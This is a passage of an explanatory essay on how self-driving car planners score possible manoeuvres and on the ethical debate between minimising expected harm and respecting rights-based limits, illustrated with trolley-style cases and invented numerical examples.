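# Self-Driving Car Collision Decisions and the Limits of Utilitarian Optimisation

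## How a self-driving car chooses a manoeuvre, and how the trolley problem came to be applied to it

A self-driving car is a vehicle whose software does all the driving, at least in some areas or conditions, without needing a human ready to take over. Waymo, which already carries paying passengers in such cars, reports in its blog post *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) that they have driven well over 100 million miles on their own, with less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. The cars still crash sometimes, and what a car does in the second before a crash follows from choices people made long before about which outcomes the software should treat as bad, and how bad.

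A self-driving car may be able to spare two pedestrians only by endangering a cyclist or its own passenger. Its software needs some way to rank the options, and the simplest proposal, the utilitarian one, is to add up the expected harm to everyone and take the option with the least. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers disagree about whether this is morally acceptable, what should replace it if it is not, and whether any ranking fixed in advance can do the job. The software works rather differently from popular accounts of the dispute, which tend to picture a machine choosing which of two victims to hit.

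### From sensors to steering

For more than two decades, most developers built driving software as a chain of separate stages, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes. Cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and satellite positioning supply raw data. A localisation stage matches the data to a stored map to locate the car. Perception software detects and classifies nearby objects and estimates their positions and speeds. Prediction software then forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds. The planning stage uses all this to produce a path for the car, and a control stage turns the path into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

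Each stage of the chain passes estimates to the next. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes a planner that Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp built at the Technical University of Munich. The planner uses a neural network to predict the most likely path of every other road user, with a bell-shaped spread of probability around it. The software then compares that spread with the car's own planned positions at each moment to estimate the probability of a collision.

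*A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) divides planning into route planning (which streets to take), behaviour planning (whether to follow, yield or change lane) and trajectory planning (the exact short-term path). The moral argument mostly concerns the last two, where the motion planner, a part of the car's software, compares possible paths many times a second and picks one.

*Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes an older planner, with public code, from the Chinese company Baidu. The planner places rows of points across the road ahead, far enough to cover at least eight seconds or 200 metres. It joins the points with smooth curves, gives each curve a penalty, and searches for the chain of curves with the lowest total. Curves are penalised for jerky steering, straying from the ideal line, and coming close to obstacles. The obstacle penalty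 is zero beyond a certain distance, rises as the gap narrows, and jumps to a very large number once the car enters a safety buffer. A similar search then sets the speed along the path. The system can react to an emergency within 100 milliseconds, compared with the 300 milliseconds that Fan and colleagues give for a normal human driver.

The cycle then starts again with new data. A bystander might see one swerve, but it results from many successive choices, and the planner may drop a manoeuvre it has begun if the next estimates differ.

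### The formula that ranks the paths

Engineers call the scoring formula the objective function. Some planners minimise a cost and others maximise a score, which comes to the same thing. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) writes the choice in one line:

τ* = arg max s(τ, o)

Here τ is a candidate path, o is the current sensor data, s is the score, and τ* is the highest-scoring path. According to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), the score usually includes distance, comfort, safety, energy use and the probability of a collision.

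A planner weighs some factors against each other, so a lot of progress can outweigh a little discomfort. Other factors are hard constraints, which a path must meet whatever its score. In Baidu's planner, the traffic rules are hard constraints, while the decision to yield to another vehicle, overtake it or edge around it is open to trade-offs.

A scoring formula in wide use among researchers has both. It belongs to NAVSIM, a public benchmark that replays recorded traffic and grades the four-second path a planner proposes. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FlowR2A*, set out its first version in full:

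score = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

The bracket contains three weighted terms. EP is progress along the route, TTC measures whether the car would avoid a collision if it held its course for another second, and C is comfort. The two factors in front can reduce the score or set it to 0. NC is 0 if the car is at fault for hitting another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise. DAC is 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area, and 1 otherwise. A path with perfect comfort, no collision within the next second and 60% of the possible progress scores 10/12, or about 0.83. If the same path ends in a collision with a stationary object, it scores at most half that.

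The formula makes a crude moral distinction by ranking objects below people, but it has no term for how many people a path would hit or how badly it would hurt them. A path that clips one cyclist and a path that runs down five pedestrians both score zero. So does a path that mounts an empty pavement to spare a pedestrian, because it leaves the drivable area. NAVSIM compares research systems on everyday driving and is not evidence of what any company runs in its cars. Still, *ReactDrive* (2026), a paper from November, uses the same formula with the same default weights, so this is how a good part of the field currently measures good driving.

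Other planners do include harm in the objective. Geisslinger and colleagues define the risk to a road user as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, with harm measured on a scale from 0 to 1. They estimate harm from American crash records, using the masses and speeds of the parties, the angle and area of impact, and whether a person is inside a vehicle, walking or cycling. They deliberately leave out age and gender. Their planner also sets a maximum acceptable risk, which it may exceed only when it can find no acceptable path below it. Designers must also choose whose risk to count. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) gives three versions of the risk cost. The egoistic version counts only the risk to the car itself, the altruistic version counts only the risk that the car imposes on others, and the collective version counts both.

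### When one network replaces the stages

Much of the industry is now moving away from hand-written stages. In an end-to-end system, one neural network takes in sensor data and puts out steering and acceleration, or a path. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that Tesla's version 12, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with such a network. One reason for the change is that rules never cover every odd situation on the street. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) stresses another, which is that separate stages fit together badly. For example, engineers may tune perception for detection scores that have little to do with planning.

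Training usually has two phases. The network first imitates recordings of competent human drivers. In the second phase, reinforcement learning, it tries out manoeuvres, often in simulation, and a reward signal makes it more likely to choose those that keep larger safety margins, run smoothly and need fewer human interventions.

This changes where the moral weights are found. In the first phase, nobody writes them down. The network is trained to drive like humans, so it picks up whatever balance human drivers strike between their own safety and other people's, along with what Nebot and Berrio Perez call "human-style biases". In the second phase, people again write an objective, as a reward that shapes the network during training. Once the car is on the road, there may be no line of code that shows an inspector how much weight the car gives a cyclist's safety.

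That picture fits the purest designs, but many learned systems keep a visible scoring step. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026), from the research laboratory of the French supplier Valeo, describes a network that proposes 64 paths and predicts six sub-scores for each, covering matters such as safety, comfort and progress. Engineers can make the car more cautious by changing the weights on the sub-scores, without retraining the network. Li and colleagues found the same in their own system. When they tripled the weight on time-to-collision, the time-to-collision score rose from 96.0 to 97.1, while the progress score fell from 90.1 to 88.0.

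The change preserves hard constraints less reliably. Li and colleagues found that when they asked their network only for high-scoring paths, it proposed aggressive ones that broke the constraints to make more progress. The best-scoring paths lie right beside the forbidden region, and a network that generates paths tends to blur sharp boundaries. They had to add finer safety signals to fix this. A network can thus learn to break, on rare occasions, a rule that its programmer meant to be absolute, which is one reason to check learned paths by other means. Waymo's learned model keeps an explicit list of objects, and a separate validation layer checks each path the model generates before the car follows it.

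In all these designs, people set the objective before the car meets the situation, whether as a cost in the planner, a reward in training or a choice of which drivers to imitate.

### Expected utility, and two views of right action

The standard mathematics for choosing under uncertainty is expected utility. List the possible outcomes of an action, multiply the value of each by its probability, and add up the results:

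EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

For each possible action a, the car multiplies the probability of each outcome, P(o | a), by the value of that outcome, U(o), and adds the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. *The folly of trolleys* (Roff, 2018) explains how this works for a machine that never observes its surroundings completely. The software holds a set of probabilities about the state of the road and updates them with each observation. It chooses actions by their expected reward over a sequence of steps, with later rewards counting for less. The engineer has to define the task and the reward because the method cannot supply them. On a moral dilemma, Roff writes, "unless one already knows the right answer, the math cannot help."

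Nothing in the formula is utilitarian as it stands. U could measure punctuality. Utilitarianism is the view that the right act or rule is the one with the best total consequences for everyone, counted equally. It enters when U covers the good and bad that happen to every person affected, with the same weight for each. If only injuries matter, maximising U means minimising expected harm, which is the sum, over everyone affected, of the probability of each injury times its severity:

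EH(a) = Σ p(i, k | a) × h(k)

The sum is over every person i and every kind of injury k, where h(k) is the severity of the injury. It is close to the first term of Geisslinger and colleagues' risk cost, which is the average risk over all the road users the car has detected.

The main opposing view holds that there are deontological constraints, moral limits on what may be done to a person even when doing it would produce less total harm. Chatfield (2014), in *Automated ethics*, gives the example of premeditated murder, which on a deontological view is wrong in itself, whatever good might come of it. Such a constraint resembles an engineer's hard constraint, but it is awkward to code as one because every path through traffic carries some chance of hurting someone, and a car forbidden to impose any risk could not drive at all. Whoever wants to code such a limit has to specify how much risk,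 to whom and by what means, is impermissible.

### From the runaway tram to the tunnel

Philosophers have long used a few imagined cases to contrast these two views. The English philosopher Philippa Foot published the first well-known one in 1967, in an article on abortion. The driver of a runaway tram can steer onto either of two tracks, one with five men working on it and the other with one man, and anyone on the track the tram enters will die. Foot compared the driver with a judge who can stop a murderous riot only by framing and executing an innocent man. Both would trade one life for five, yet most people would let the driver steer towards the one man and would not let the judge frame anyone. Foot was examining the doctrine of double effect, which holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm they foresee as a side effect but may not intend the same harm, even as a means to a good end.

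The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson named the trolley problem in 1976 and gave it many of its variants. In the better-known version, as *The New Trolley Problem* points out, the person who must choose is a bystander and no longer the driver. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, lays out the three cases that recur most often:

- **Switch.** A bystander can pull a lever and send the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person and not five.
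- **Footbridge.** There is no side track. The only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a bridge into its path.
- **Transplant.** A doctor could save five dying patients with the organs of one healthy person who has come in for a check-up.

Each case trades one life for five, but people usually judge the cases differently. In a 2009 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 68% of professional philosophers would turn the trolley and 8% would not. Most people who approve of pulling the lever reject the push, and almost nobody defends the doctor. The trolley problem, strictly speaking, is to explain why these verdicts differ. Many people who believe in moral constraints would still pull the lever, because the death on the side track is not their means of saving anyone. This makes the popular summary in Times Higher Education's *Kant is my co-driver* too simple, in which pure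 utilitarians find it obvious that one should die for five and pure Kantians find it obvious that an innocent person may not be sacrificed.

Driverless vehicles appeared in this literature before newspapers covered them. Nyholm traces the idea to Frances Kamm, who imagined a self-driving ambulance in her 1996 book *Morality, Mortality*. Someone must program it beforehand either always to get dying patients to hospital as fast as possible, even if it will hit pedestrians on the way, or never to do so. Kamm asked whether the first program could ever be justified. Unlike in the tram case, whoever decides what the ambulance will do decides in advance, for all trips, without knowing who the pedestrians will be, and the same applies to self-driving cars.

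In their 2009 book *Moral Machines*, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen discussed driverless trains and asked whether trolley cases might be "one of the first frontiers for artificial morality". They expected such dilemmas to become more likely as traffic grew more complex. Chatfield brought the comparison to general readers in a 2014 essay for the magazine *Aeon*. Chatfield began with the argument for self-driving cars, which is that cars kill more than a million people a year and injure more than 50 million, largely because of human drivers. Chatfield then asked when people may hand their decisions to machines and when doing so goes too far.

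The same year, Jason Millar, a philosopher who works on the ethics of engineering, devised the tunnel problem specifically for self-driving cars. A passenger is riding in a self-driving car on a single-lane mountain road and is about to enter a narrow tunnel. A child runs into the road, trips and blocks the entrance. The car can hit the child or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill the passenger.

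There is one life on each side, so counting lives doesn't settle the choice, and one of the two people at risk may own the car. Millar used the case to ask how the car should react and who should decide, and doubted that designers have the authority to make a life-or-death decision for the passenger. In a poll of readers of the robotics site Robohub, 64% said the car should go straight on and 36% said it should swerve. Asked who should decide, 44% chose the passenger, 33% lawmakers and 12% the designer or manufacturer. The respondents were volunteers with an interest in robots, so the results are weak evidence of what the general public thinks. By about 2015 the comparison with the trolley problem had reached the mass media, and philosophers had begun to dispute whether it was sound.

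### An illustration with three options

The tram and tunnel cases have certain outcomes, whereas a motion planner works with probabilities. The following case and its numbers are invented. Two pedestrians step into the road in front of a self-driving car with one passenger. The car can brake in its lane, swerve into a cycle lane where an uninvolved cyclist is riding, or swerve into a barrier. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example counts death as the only harm and gives it a severity of 1.

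| Option | Each of two pedestrians | Cyclist | Passenger | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Swerve into cycle lane | 0 | 15% | 1% | 0.16 |
| Swerve into barrier | 0 | 0 | 12% | 0.12 |

A car programmed to minimise total harm would choose the barrier. Moving into the cycle lane would also cause less total harm than braking, even though it would endanger someone who was not otherwise involved. A car programmed to minimise only the passenger's risk would brake. One programmed to minimise only the risk to people outside the car would choose the barrier, the same choice as minimising total harm.

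The table assumes that the objects ahead are people. If the perception software gives only a 50% probability that they are people, and they would otherwise be something harmless, such as blowing plastic sheets, the expected harm of braking halves to 0.10. The uncertainty doesn't affect the barrier or the cyclist, so the other two totals stay at 0.12 and 0.16, and braking now has the lowest expected harm. At 60%, braking and the barrier are tied, because 0.6 × 0.20 equals 0.12. If the estimate rises from 55% to 65% between one planning cycle and the next, and nothing else changes, the choice switches from braking to the barrier under the same objective and moral weights.

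## The case for minimising expected harm

In the three-option example, a car that minimises expected harm steers into the barrier, giving its passenger a 12% chance of dying, to spare two strangers. The simplest defence of this choice is that fewer deaths are better than more, other things being equal. The philosopher John Taurek doubted that numbers matter in such choices. In *Etične in politične dileme programiranja samovoznih avtomobilov za odločanje o neizogibni škodi*, a Slovenian chapter on programming cars for unavoidable harm, Klampfer (2022) reconstructs the argument that a defender of passenger-first cars could build on that doubt. On this view, more deaths are no worse than fewer, either for the people affected or impersonally. When everyone has an equal claim to survive, fairness calls for giving each person an equal chance, such as by tossing a coin, and it is not wrong for a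 car to save its one passenger rather than five pedestrians.

Klampfer rejects using a coin toss to choose between groups of different sizes. With one person on each side, a coin toss seems fair. But if it remains the right method when a second, third and fourth person join one side, the extra people make no difference to the decision, and it is hard to see how their lives count equally with the others. A coin toss would also leave more people dead who should have been saved.

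This argument may persuade the passenger that hitting the barrier was better overall, but it gives them no reason to think the rule was good for them personally. A more ambitious argument is meant to provide one.

### Lower risk for everyone, judged in advance

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, developed the argument in reply to a worry about introducing self-driving cars at all. The philosopher Patrick Lin had pointed out that if such cars halved the 32,000 American road deaths a year, the 16,000 lives saved would be a net figure. The cars might save 20,000 people and still be involved in 4,000 deaths that would not otherwise have happened. Those 4,000 people would die, apparently for the benefit of others.

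Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin answer that a measure is in a person's interest if it improves that person's chances at the time of the decision, whatever happens afterwards. Someone who flies from Egypt to South Africa because flying is safer than going by boat has chosen prudently even if the plane crashes. Similarly, having a glued-in windscreen was in a crash victim's interest even if it delayed the rescue long enough for the victim to bleed to death.

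The same reasoning extends to crash programming. Let r(i) be the chance that person i dies in a crash with a self-driving car over the coming year, under some rule. The expected number of deaths, D, is the sum of everyone's chances:

D = r(1) + r(2) + … + r(N)

If a rule leads to D expected deaths among N people and the risk falls evenly on all of them, each person's chance of dying is D/N. The rule with the fewest expected deaths therefore gives everyone the lowest chance of dying, so people can accept it out of self-interest, even if they don't care about strangers. The passenger whose car hits the barrier was unlucky, but that passenger's risk beforehand was still lower under this rule than under the alternatives.

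Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin make their argument on the condition that introducing the cars does not raise the risks of any identifiable group. They are not utilitarians. They hold that a liberal state may not violate one person's fundamental rights no matter how much others benefit, so they cannot waive the condition for a large total gain. In *Selbstfahrende Autos und Trolley-Probleme* (2016), a later paper on programming that weighs potential victims against each other, Hevelke treats a higher risk for certain groups as one of the central issues.

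People who walk or cycle and never ride in a car are the obvious group to check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two kinds of emergency are equally common in a town. In one, a car must either hit two pedestrians or sacrifice its only passenger. In the other, a car must either sacrifice its two passengers or swerve and kill one pedestrian. For each pair of emergencies, three possible rules give these deaths:

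| Rule | Pedestrians | Passengers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect passengers first | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Minimise deaths | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Protect pedestrians first | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Someone who never rides in cars is much safer if cars minimise deaths than if they put passengers first, and safer still if cars put pedestrians first. Someone who never walks is safest when passengers come first. If the town as a whole spends as much time on foot as in cars, minimising deaths is the safest rule only for people who walk for between a third and two thirds of their time in traffic.

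Whether the condition holds therefore depends on what harm-minimising cars are compared with. Berkey (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, notes wide agreement that self-driving cars will significantly reduce injuries and deaths. If so, people who never ride in them will probably be safer among harm-minimising cars than among today's human drivers. But engineers could program the same cars to protect these people more, so they can fairly ask why the comparison should be with today's roads. A utilitarian can answer that passengers count as much as pedestrians and that total harm is lower under the harm-minimising rule. That may be a good answer, but it no longer shows that the rule is best for each person.

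### A prisoner's dilemma between car owners

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller made the best-known argument from self-interest in 2017. They asked whether each owner should choose the car's ethics setting, which determines how much weight its passengers get relative to other people, or whether the law should impose one setting on all cars. They tried to avoid moral disagreement by asking only what rational owners would want for themselves. Hübner and White (2018) explain this reasoning in detail in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*.

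The lecture slides *Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022) reproduce the numerical model. Three people travel in two cars, two in one and one in the other, and each person is equally likely to be the one travelling alone. If the cars minimise harm, the lone traveller dies. If each car protects its own occupants, the occupants of one car die, and it is equally likely to be either car, so the expected number of deaths is 1.5. Each person's chance of dying is one in three under the harm-minimising rule and one in two under the selfish one.

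If we also assume that each car's setting is equally likely to prevail when the two conflict, we can turn this into a full payoff table. Each entry is one owner's chance of dying in such an emergency.

| The owner's setting | Everyone else minimises harm | Everyone else protects their own occupants |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise harm | 33% | 67% |
| Protect own occupants | 17% | 50% |

If one owner chooses self-protection while everyone else minimises harm, that owner is in the fuller car in two thirds of collisions, and both programs protect that car. In the other third, the owner is alone, the two programs conflict, and the owner dies half the time. The owner's overall chance of dying in a collision is therefore one sixth, or about 17%.

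In both columns the owner is safer with the self-protective setting. Every owner who cares only about survival will choose it, and all of them end up at 50% instead of 33%. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, yet all do worse when all defect. Hübner and White add that selfish owners gradually crowd out the moral ones, because many people who would accept a sacrifice as part of a general practice would refuse to make it alone, and will switch too. Even selfish owners therefore have reason to want the law to impose harm minimisation from the start.

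The result depends on people not knowing which position they will be in. A commuter who always drives alone would die in every such emergency under the mandate but in only half of them under universal self-protection, and so has no selfish reason to vote for the mandate. A parent who always travels with a child would never die under the mandate.

The table also compares only two rules. It shows that harm minimisation beats universal self-protection, but a law telling every car to brake in its lane might beat self-protection too. As Hübner and White explain, Gogoll and Müller need a second step to single out harm minimisation, and it closely follows an argument by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi imagined a person choosing how a society of N people should distribute its goods, with the same chance, 1/N, of ending up in each position. That person's expected utility is

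EU = Σ (1/N) × U(i)

where U(i) is the utility of position i. This is just the average utility of the society, so a self-interested chooser who maximises expected utility picks what a utilitarian would pick. (Someone who feared the worst position more than this would choose differently, for instance by maximin.)

Harsanyi used equal chances as a moral device to make the chooser impartial. Gogoll and Müller treat them as a fact about ignorance, because nobody can foresee their place in a future accident. The chances are not strictly equal, though, since people know whether they cycle to work, drive alone or own a car. This objection doesn't apply to equal chances as a moral device, but anyone who uses them that way has already decided that the choice should be impartial, and can no longer claim to have started from self-interest alone.

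Pedestrians cause a further difficulty because they have no car setting to choose. Two car owners can each endanger the other, so both gain from agreeing to spare each other. An owner who never walks gets nothing from pedestrians in return for sparing them.

Klampfer ranks the four outcomes in the same order, with riding in a protective car among harm-minimising ones as the best for the individual, but adds a reason for a mandate based on the risk to pedestrians. A car that always puts its passengers first makes them safer by endangering other people, who had no say in the purchase. Economists call such harm to others a negative externality. Governments already limit exhaust emissions and speeds and require safety inspections and insurance for similar reasons. This argument holds even if risk is unevenly spread, and it covers people who never ride. However, it only gives the state a reason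 to stop owners shifting risk onto others, which a rule that put pedestrians first would also do, so it doesn't establish that cars should minimise total harm. Klampfer also grants that externalities do not always justify a ban, since most countries allow the sale of large SUVs although these are more dangerous to other road users.

Klampfer proposes a softened rule that minimises total harm, provided the distribution is fair, and permits slight partiality towards oneself. An owner could then have a car that favours its passengers a little, but not regardless of the harm to others. Klampfer thinks such a car would be easier to sell and would narrow the gap surveys have found between the cars people want others to use and the cars they would buy themselves.

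Hübner and White object that Gogoll and Müller's reasoning would also justify the survival lottery, a thought experiment by John Harris. Each member of a society receives a number. When two or more patients need different organs and none are available, a computer draws a number, and doctors kill the person who holds it and give the organs to the patients. Everyone is more likely to receive an organ than to be killed for one, so the lottery improves everyone's prospects, and a self-interested person who knew nothing of their future health should agree to it. Most people find the scheme monstrous. If improving everyone's prospects cannot justify the lottery, it cannot be enough on its own to justify a crash rule.

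### Planning a crash in advance

A human driver who swerves into a cyclist may have had under a second to react, and people tend to forgive a bad reflex. In Pan's summary, Gogoll and Müller observe that nobody expects a driver who suddenly meets something like the tunnel case to follow a moral principle. A computer has no adrenalin, can use far more information, and needs some default response. The people who write its objective have months to think, study crash records, invite criticism, and test the result in simulation before anyone is in danger.

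Handing the decision back to a person is rarely an option. In *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars* (2018), Nyholm notes that human reactions are often too slow, and compares refusing to plan for crashes with leaving the lifeboats off the *Titanic* because the ship was thought unsinkable. Lin notes in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* (2015) that physics makes some crashes unavoidable, and that slamming on the brakes can itself be too dangerous.

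Leaving out an explicit ethics setting doesn't make a car's software neutral. As Hübner and White note, the general control software will make the car react in some way even if nobody planned the reaction. The NAVSIM score, for example, is zero whether a car hits one cyclist or five pedestrians, so the number of people hit makes no difference to the score, though probably no one intended that as an ethical position. *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* defends leaving such settings out, with utilitarian and deontological arguments against both owner-chosen and mandatory ones. Doing so may still be wise if an explicit setting would be misused or would frighten buyers.

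Planning also changes the scale of the decision, because a driver makes one choice in one emergency while a designer chooses how a whole fleet will behave. In a thousand emergencies like the three-option example, a fleet that steered into the barrier would kill about 120 people, and a fleet that braked would kill about 200. A single driver who braked would have an excuse, but a designer who knowingly chose the braking rule would have to explain the 80 extra deaths.

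This is a strong argument for planning ahead, but a weaker one for any particular conclusion. A designer can decide just as calmly that a car should never steer into an uninvolved cyclist. Planning ahead also removes an excuse that utilitarians might have wanted to keep. A driver who hits a cyclist in a panic has not chosen a victim, but a company that programs its cars to enter the cycle lane when doing so lowers expected harm has decided in advance that cyclists will sometimes be hit. The case for minimising harm still needs a further premise, either that lives can be added up or that the rule is in everyone's interest.

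### Utilitarian aims and non-utilitarian software

Utilitarianism can be a criterion of rightness, which defines what makes a choice right, or a decision procedure, in which a person or machine calculates consequences and acts on the result. Someone can accept the criterion and reject the procedure. For example, a doctor who wants the best results for patients may do better by following a checklist than by working out the expected benefit of each step.

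The legal scholar Jeffrey Gurney, whose work Nyholm discusses, assumed that utilitarians would want the car itself to estimate expected utility, since a computer could do this more quickly and reliably than any human. Nyholm doubts that this follows. If people are afraid of cars that might sacrifice them, a utilitarian may prefer cars that protect their passengers, because more people will then switch to self-driving cars and fewer will die overall.

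Some invented figures show how large the effect could be. Suppose that over a certain distance human drivers cause 100 deaths, harm-minimising cars cause 20 and passenger-protecting cars cause 22. If harm-minimising cars take over 40% of the driving, the total is 68 deaths. If passenger-protecting cars take over 80%, it is about 38. Passenger-protecting cars prevent about 30 more deaths, despite their worse crash rule, because most of the benefit comes from replacing human drivers. For this reason, Klampfer calls it misleading to describe a car as "utilitarian" when it reduces harm in individual crashes but is too unpopular to reduce the total.

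The working paper *Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) treats this as a regulator's trade-off. Harm minimisation is efficient once a crash is unavoidable, but it discourages people from adopting the safer technology. The best achievable degree of passenger protection depends on how much safer the cars are than human drivers, how much drivers care about others, and how reluctant they are to switch. Klampfer suggests that governments could ease this trade-off without banning cars that put passengers first, through subsidies, lower road charges or a harm-minimising default that owners may change. These measures restrict freedom less than a mandate, and if they work, they make passenger-first programming less necessary.

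It also matters whose choice we are judging. Nyholm asks whether the moral agent is the car, its designer or the regulator, and remarks that a car trying to maximise utility might do best by telling passengers whatever they want to hear and then crashing in the utilitarian way. A regulator with the same aim would have strong reason to forbid this, because people could go back to driving themselves if even one such deception were exposed.

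An act utilitarian judges each action by its own consequences, while a rule utilitarian judges an action by whether it follows the rule that would have the best consequences if people generally adopted it. The two views are closer for self-driving cars than in most of ethics, because the designer's action is to give thousands of cars a rule. An act utilitarian therefore has to count everything that follows from the rule, including how buyers and other road users respond to it.

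They differ again over single manoeuvres. In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car can either brake, in which case the motorcycle will kill the pedestrians, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, which will kill the rider and save the crowd. If each manoeuvre is judged by its own consequences, the car must ram the motorcyclist. Keeling thinks braking is permissible and concludes that harm cannot be the only thing that matters.

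A rule utilitarian can agree about the braking for a different reason. Cars permitted to ram people would sometimes do so by mistake, after misjudging a skid that the rider was about to correct, and few people would want to share a road with them. Similar reasons count against the survival lottery, since patients would avoid hospitals and healthy people would live in fear. These replies are serious, but they depend on the facts. If the software became nearly infallible and the public got used to it, this case against ramming would weaken, but many critics would still think ramming just as wrong.

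### The motorcyclist with the helmet

One objection to harm minimisation is itself utilitarian. Lin and Noah Goodall, a transportation researcher, discuss a self-driving car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. The rider with the helmet is more likely to survive, so a car that minimises expected harm will aim for that rider, who becomes the target for having been careful. If the practice became known, it might also discourage people from wearing helmets, which would lead to more deaths.

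Minimising expected harm favours hitting a helmeted rider over an unhelmeted one because expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, and any protection lowers severity. For the same reason, a planner like Geisslinger and colleagues', which estimates harm partly by whether a person is inside a vehicle, will tend to steer towards an occupied car rather than a pedestrian. That seems much less objectionable, perhaps because car occupants create most of the danger in the encounter, whereas a helmeted rider creates no more danger than an unhelmeted one.

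Utilitarians usually reply by counting the long-run effect on behaviour, which at first seems too small to help their case. Suppose one rider in 20 has a serious crash at some point, and a helmet lowers the chance of dying in it from 10% to 6%. Helmets then save 20 lives per 10,000 riders. If self-driving cars single out only one helmeted rider per 100,000, no sensible person would take the helmet off to avoid that risk.

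But the benefit of steering towards helmeted riders is just as small. Among a million riders there would be ten such emergencies, and choosing the helmeted rider each time would save 0.4 lives. Each person who stops wearing a helmet adds 0.002 expected deaths, so the gain would disappear if a news story or an exaggerated fear led just 200 of the million riders to stop. On these invented figures, a utilitarian should tell engineers to leave helmets out of the harm estimate, even if the cameras can see them. The car would then sometimes choose the manoeuvre with slightly more expected harm, but the policy would lead to less harm overall.

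Klampfer uses similar reasoning for a version in which a car must hit either a driver who is wearing a seat belt or one who is not. Fairness seems to favour hitting the unbelted driver, even though that driver's injuries would probably be worse. Klampfer argues that consequentialists can accept this choice, because a policy that lowers the risk for people who follow the traffic rules encourages everyone to be cautious.

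The reply gives the verdict that most people want, but only as long as riders' behaviour responds to crash software. If psychologists showed that the software never changed riders' habits, the utilitarian would have no reason left to spare the rider with the helmet, and that rider would still have a complaint. The case also tests Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's condition, since helmet wearers are an identifiable group and a car that aims at them raises their risk compared with one that ignores helmets.

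### Choosing a measure of harm

All these calculations assume that someone has put a number on each kind of injury. Counting only deaths is simple, but a car that did so would ignore the difference between a bruise and a severed spine. Klampfer proposes ranking human deaths first, followed by severe and lasting injuries, the deaths of animals, minor injuries and damage to property. Klampfer doesn't think the added complexity would be too much for the software, since chess programs also evaluate positions by several standards at once.

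For a planner that deals in probabilities, someone has to give each harm a numerical weight rather than only rank them. If deaths always come first, the planner must accept any number of certain amputations to remove a one-in-a-million chance of a death. Suppose a car carrying two passengers has two options. The first has a 10% chance of killing a pedestrian, and the second is certain to break both of each passenger's legs. If a death counts as 1 and each passenger's injury counts as 0.03, the expected harms are 0.10 and 0.06, so the car takes the second option. If each passenger's injury counts as 0.06, the expected harm of the second option rises to 0.12, and the car takes the first. Two utilitarians who disagree about this weight will therefore program their cars differently.

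Age is a harder case. If a car must hit either an eight-year-old or an eighty-year-old, counting lives makes the options equal, while counting years of life lost favours the child. Utilitarians promise to count everyone equally, but this can mean giving equal weight to each life or to each year of life. In his chapter in *Autonomes Fahren*, Lin argues that choosing victims by age seems to be the same evil as choosing them by race, religion or gender.

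The self-interested arguments for harm minimisation, however, favour counting years. Someone who knew nothing of their own future and wanted the longest expected life would choose a rule that spared the young, since everyone who grows old has been young first and would have had the benefit. Age differs from race in this respect. But an eighty-year-old today spent their youth among human drivers and would now bear only the disadvantage. A utilitarian who rejects life-years needs another reason, such as the resentment that a public policy of valuing the old less would cause, or the fact that cameras estimate age poorly.

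One way to find exchange rates is to infer them from what people do. ZME Science reports that researchers at the University of Osnabrück had volunteers drive through a foggy suburb in virtual reality and choose between hitting people, animals and objects. The team pooled the choices into statistical models and found that a single scale, with a value for each possible victim, seemed to account for them. Such a scale could go directly into an objective function. But it describes how drivers choose in an emergency, and the case for planning ahead began from the idea that careful people can make better choices than drivers do in an emergency.

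Klampfer would have specialists in ethics set the crash rules. Engineers have no special training in moral questions and work for managers who seek a profit. Some popular preferences about whom to save reflect prejudice against the old or against one sex. But Klampfer accepts that reasonable people hold different and equally well-founded views on how to distribute harm fairly, and that a range of crash rules may be acceptable. A motion planner needs one specific set of numbers, so someone must still choose from within that range.

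## The case for limits set by rights, fairness and responsibility

Someone can agree that people should decide in advance how a car behaves in a crash and still deny that it should always cause the least total harm. Philosophers who would limit what a car may do to people disagree about whom the limits should protect. Some would protect anyone the car would have to harm to save others, some would protect the person in the greatest danger, and some would protect whoever did nothing to cause the danger.

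### Killing, letting die and using people

Foot explained the different verdicts on the tram driver and the organ-harvesting doctor by separating negative duties, which forbid us to injure people, from positive duties, which require us to help them. Negative duties are generally stronger. Hübner and White recount another of Foot's cases, in which one patient needs a huge dose of a scarce drug that could save five others. The doctor may give the drug to the five, because the choice is only about whom to help. Taking a healthy person's organs would injure one person to help others, which Foot held to be wrong even though the numbers are the same. The tram driver will kill someone on either track, so the driver's negative duties conflict, and the driver should kill as few people as possible.

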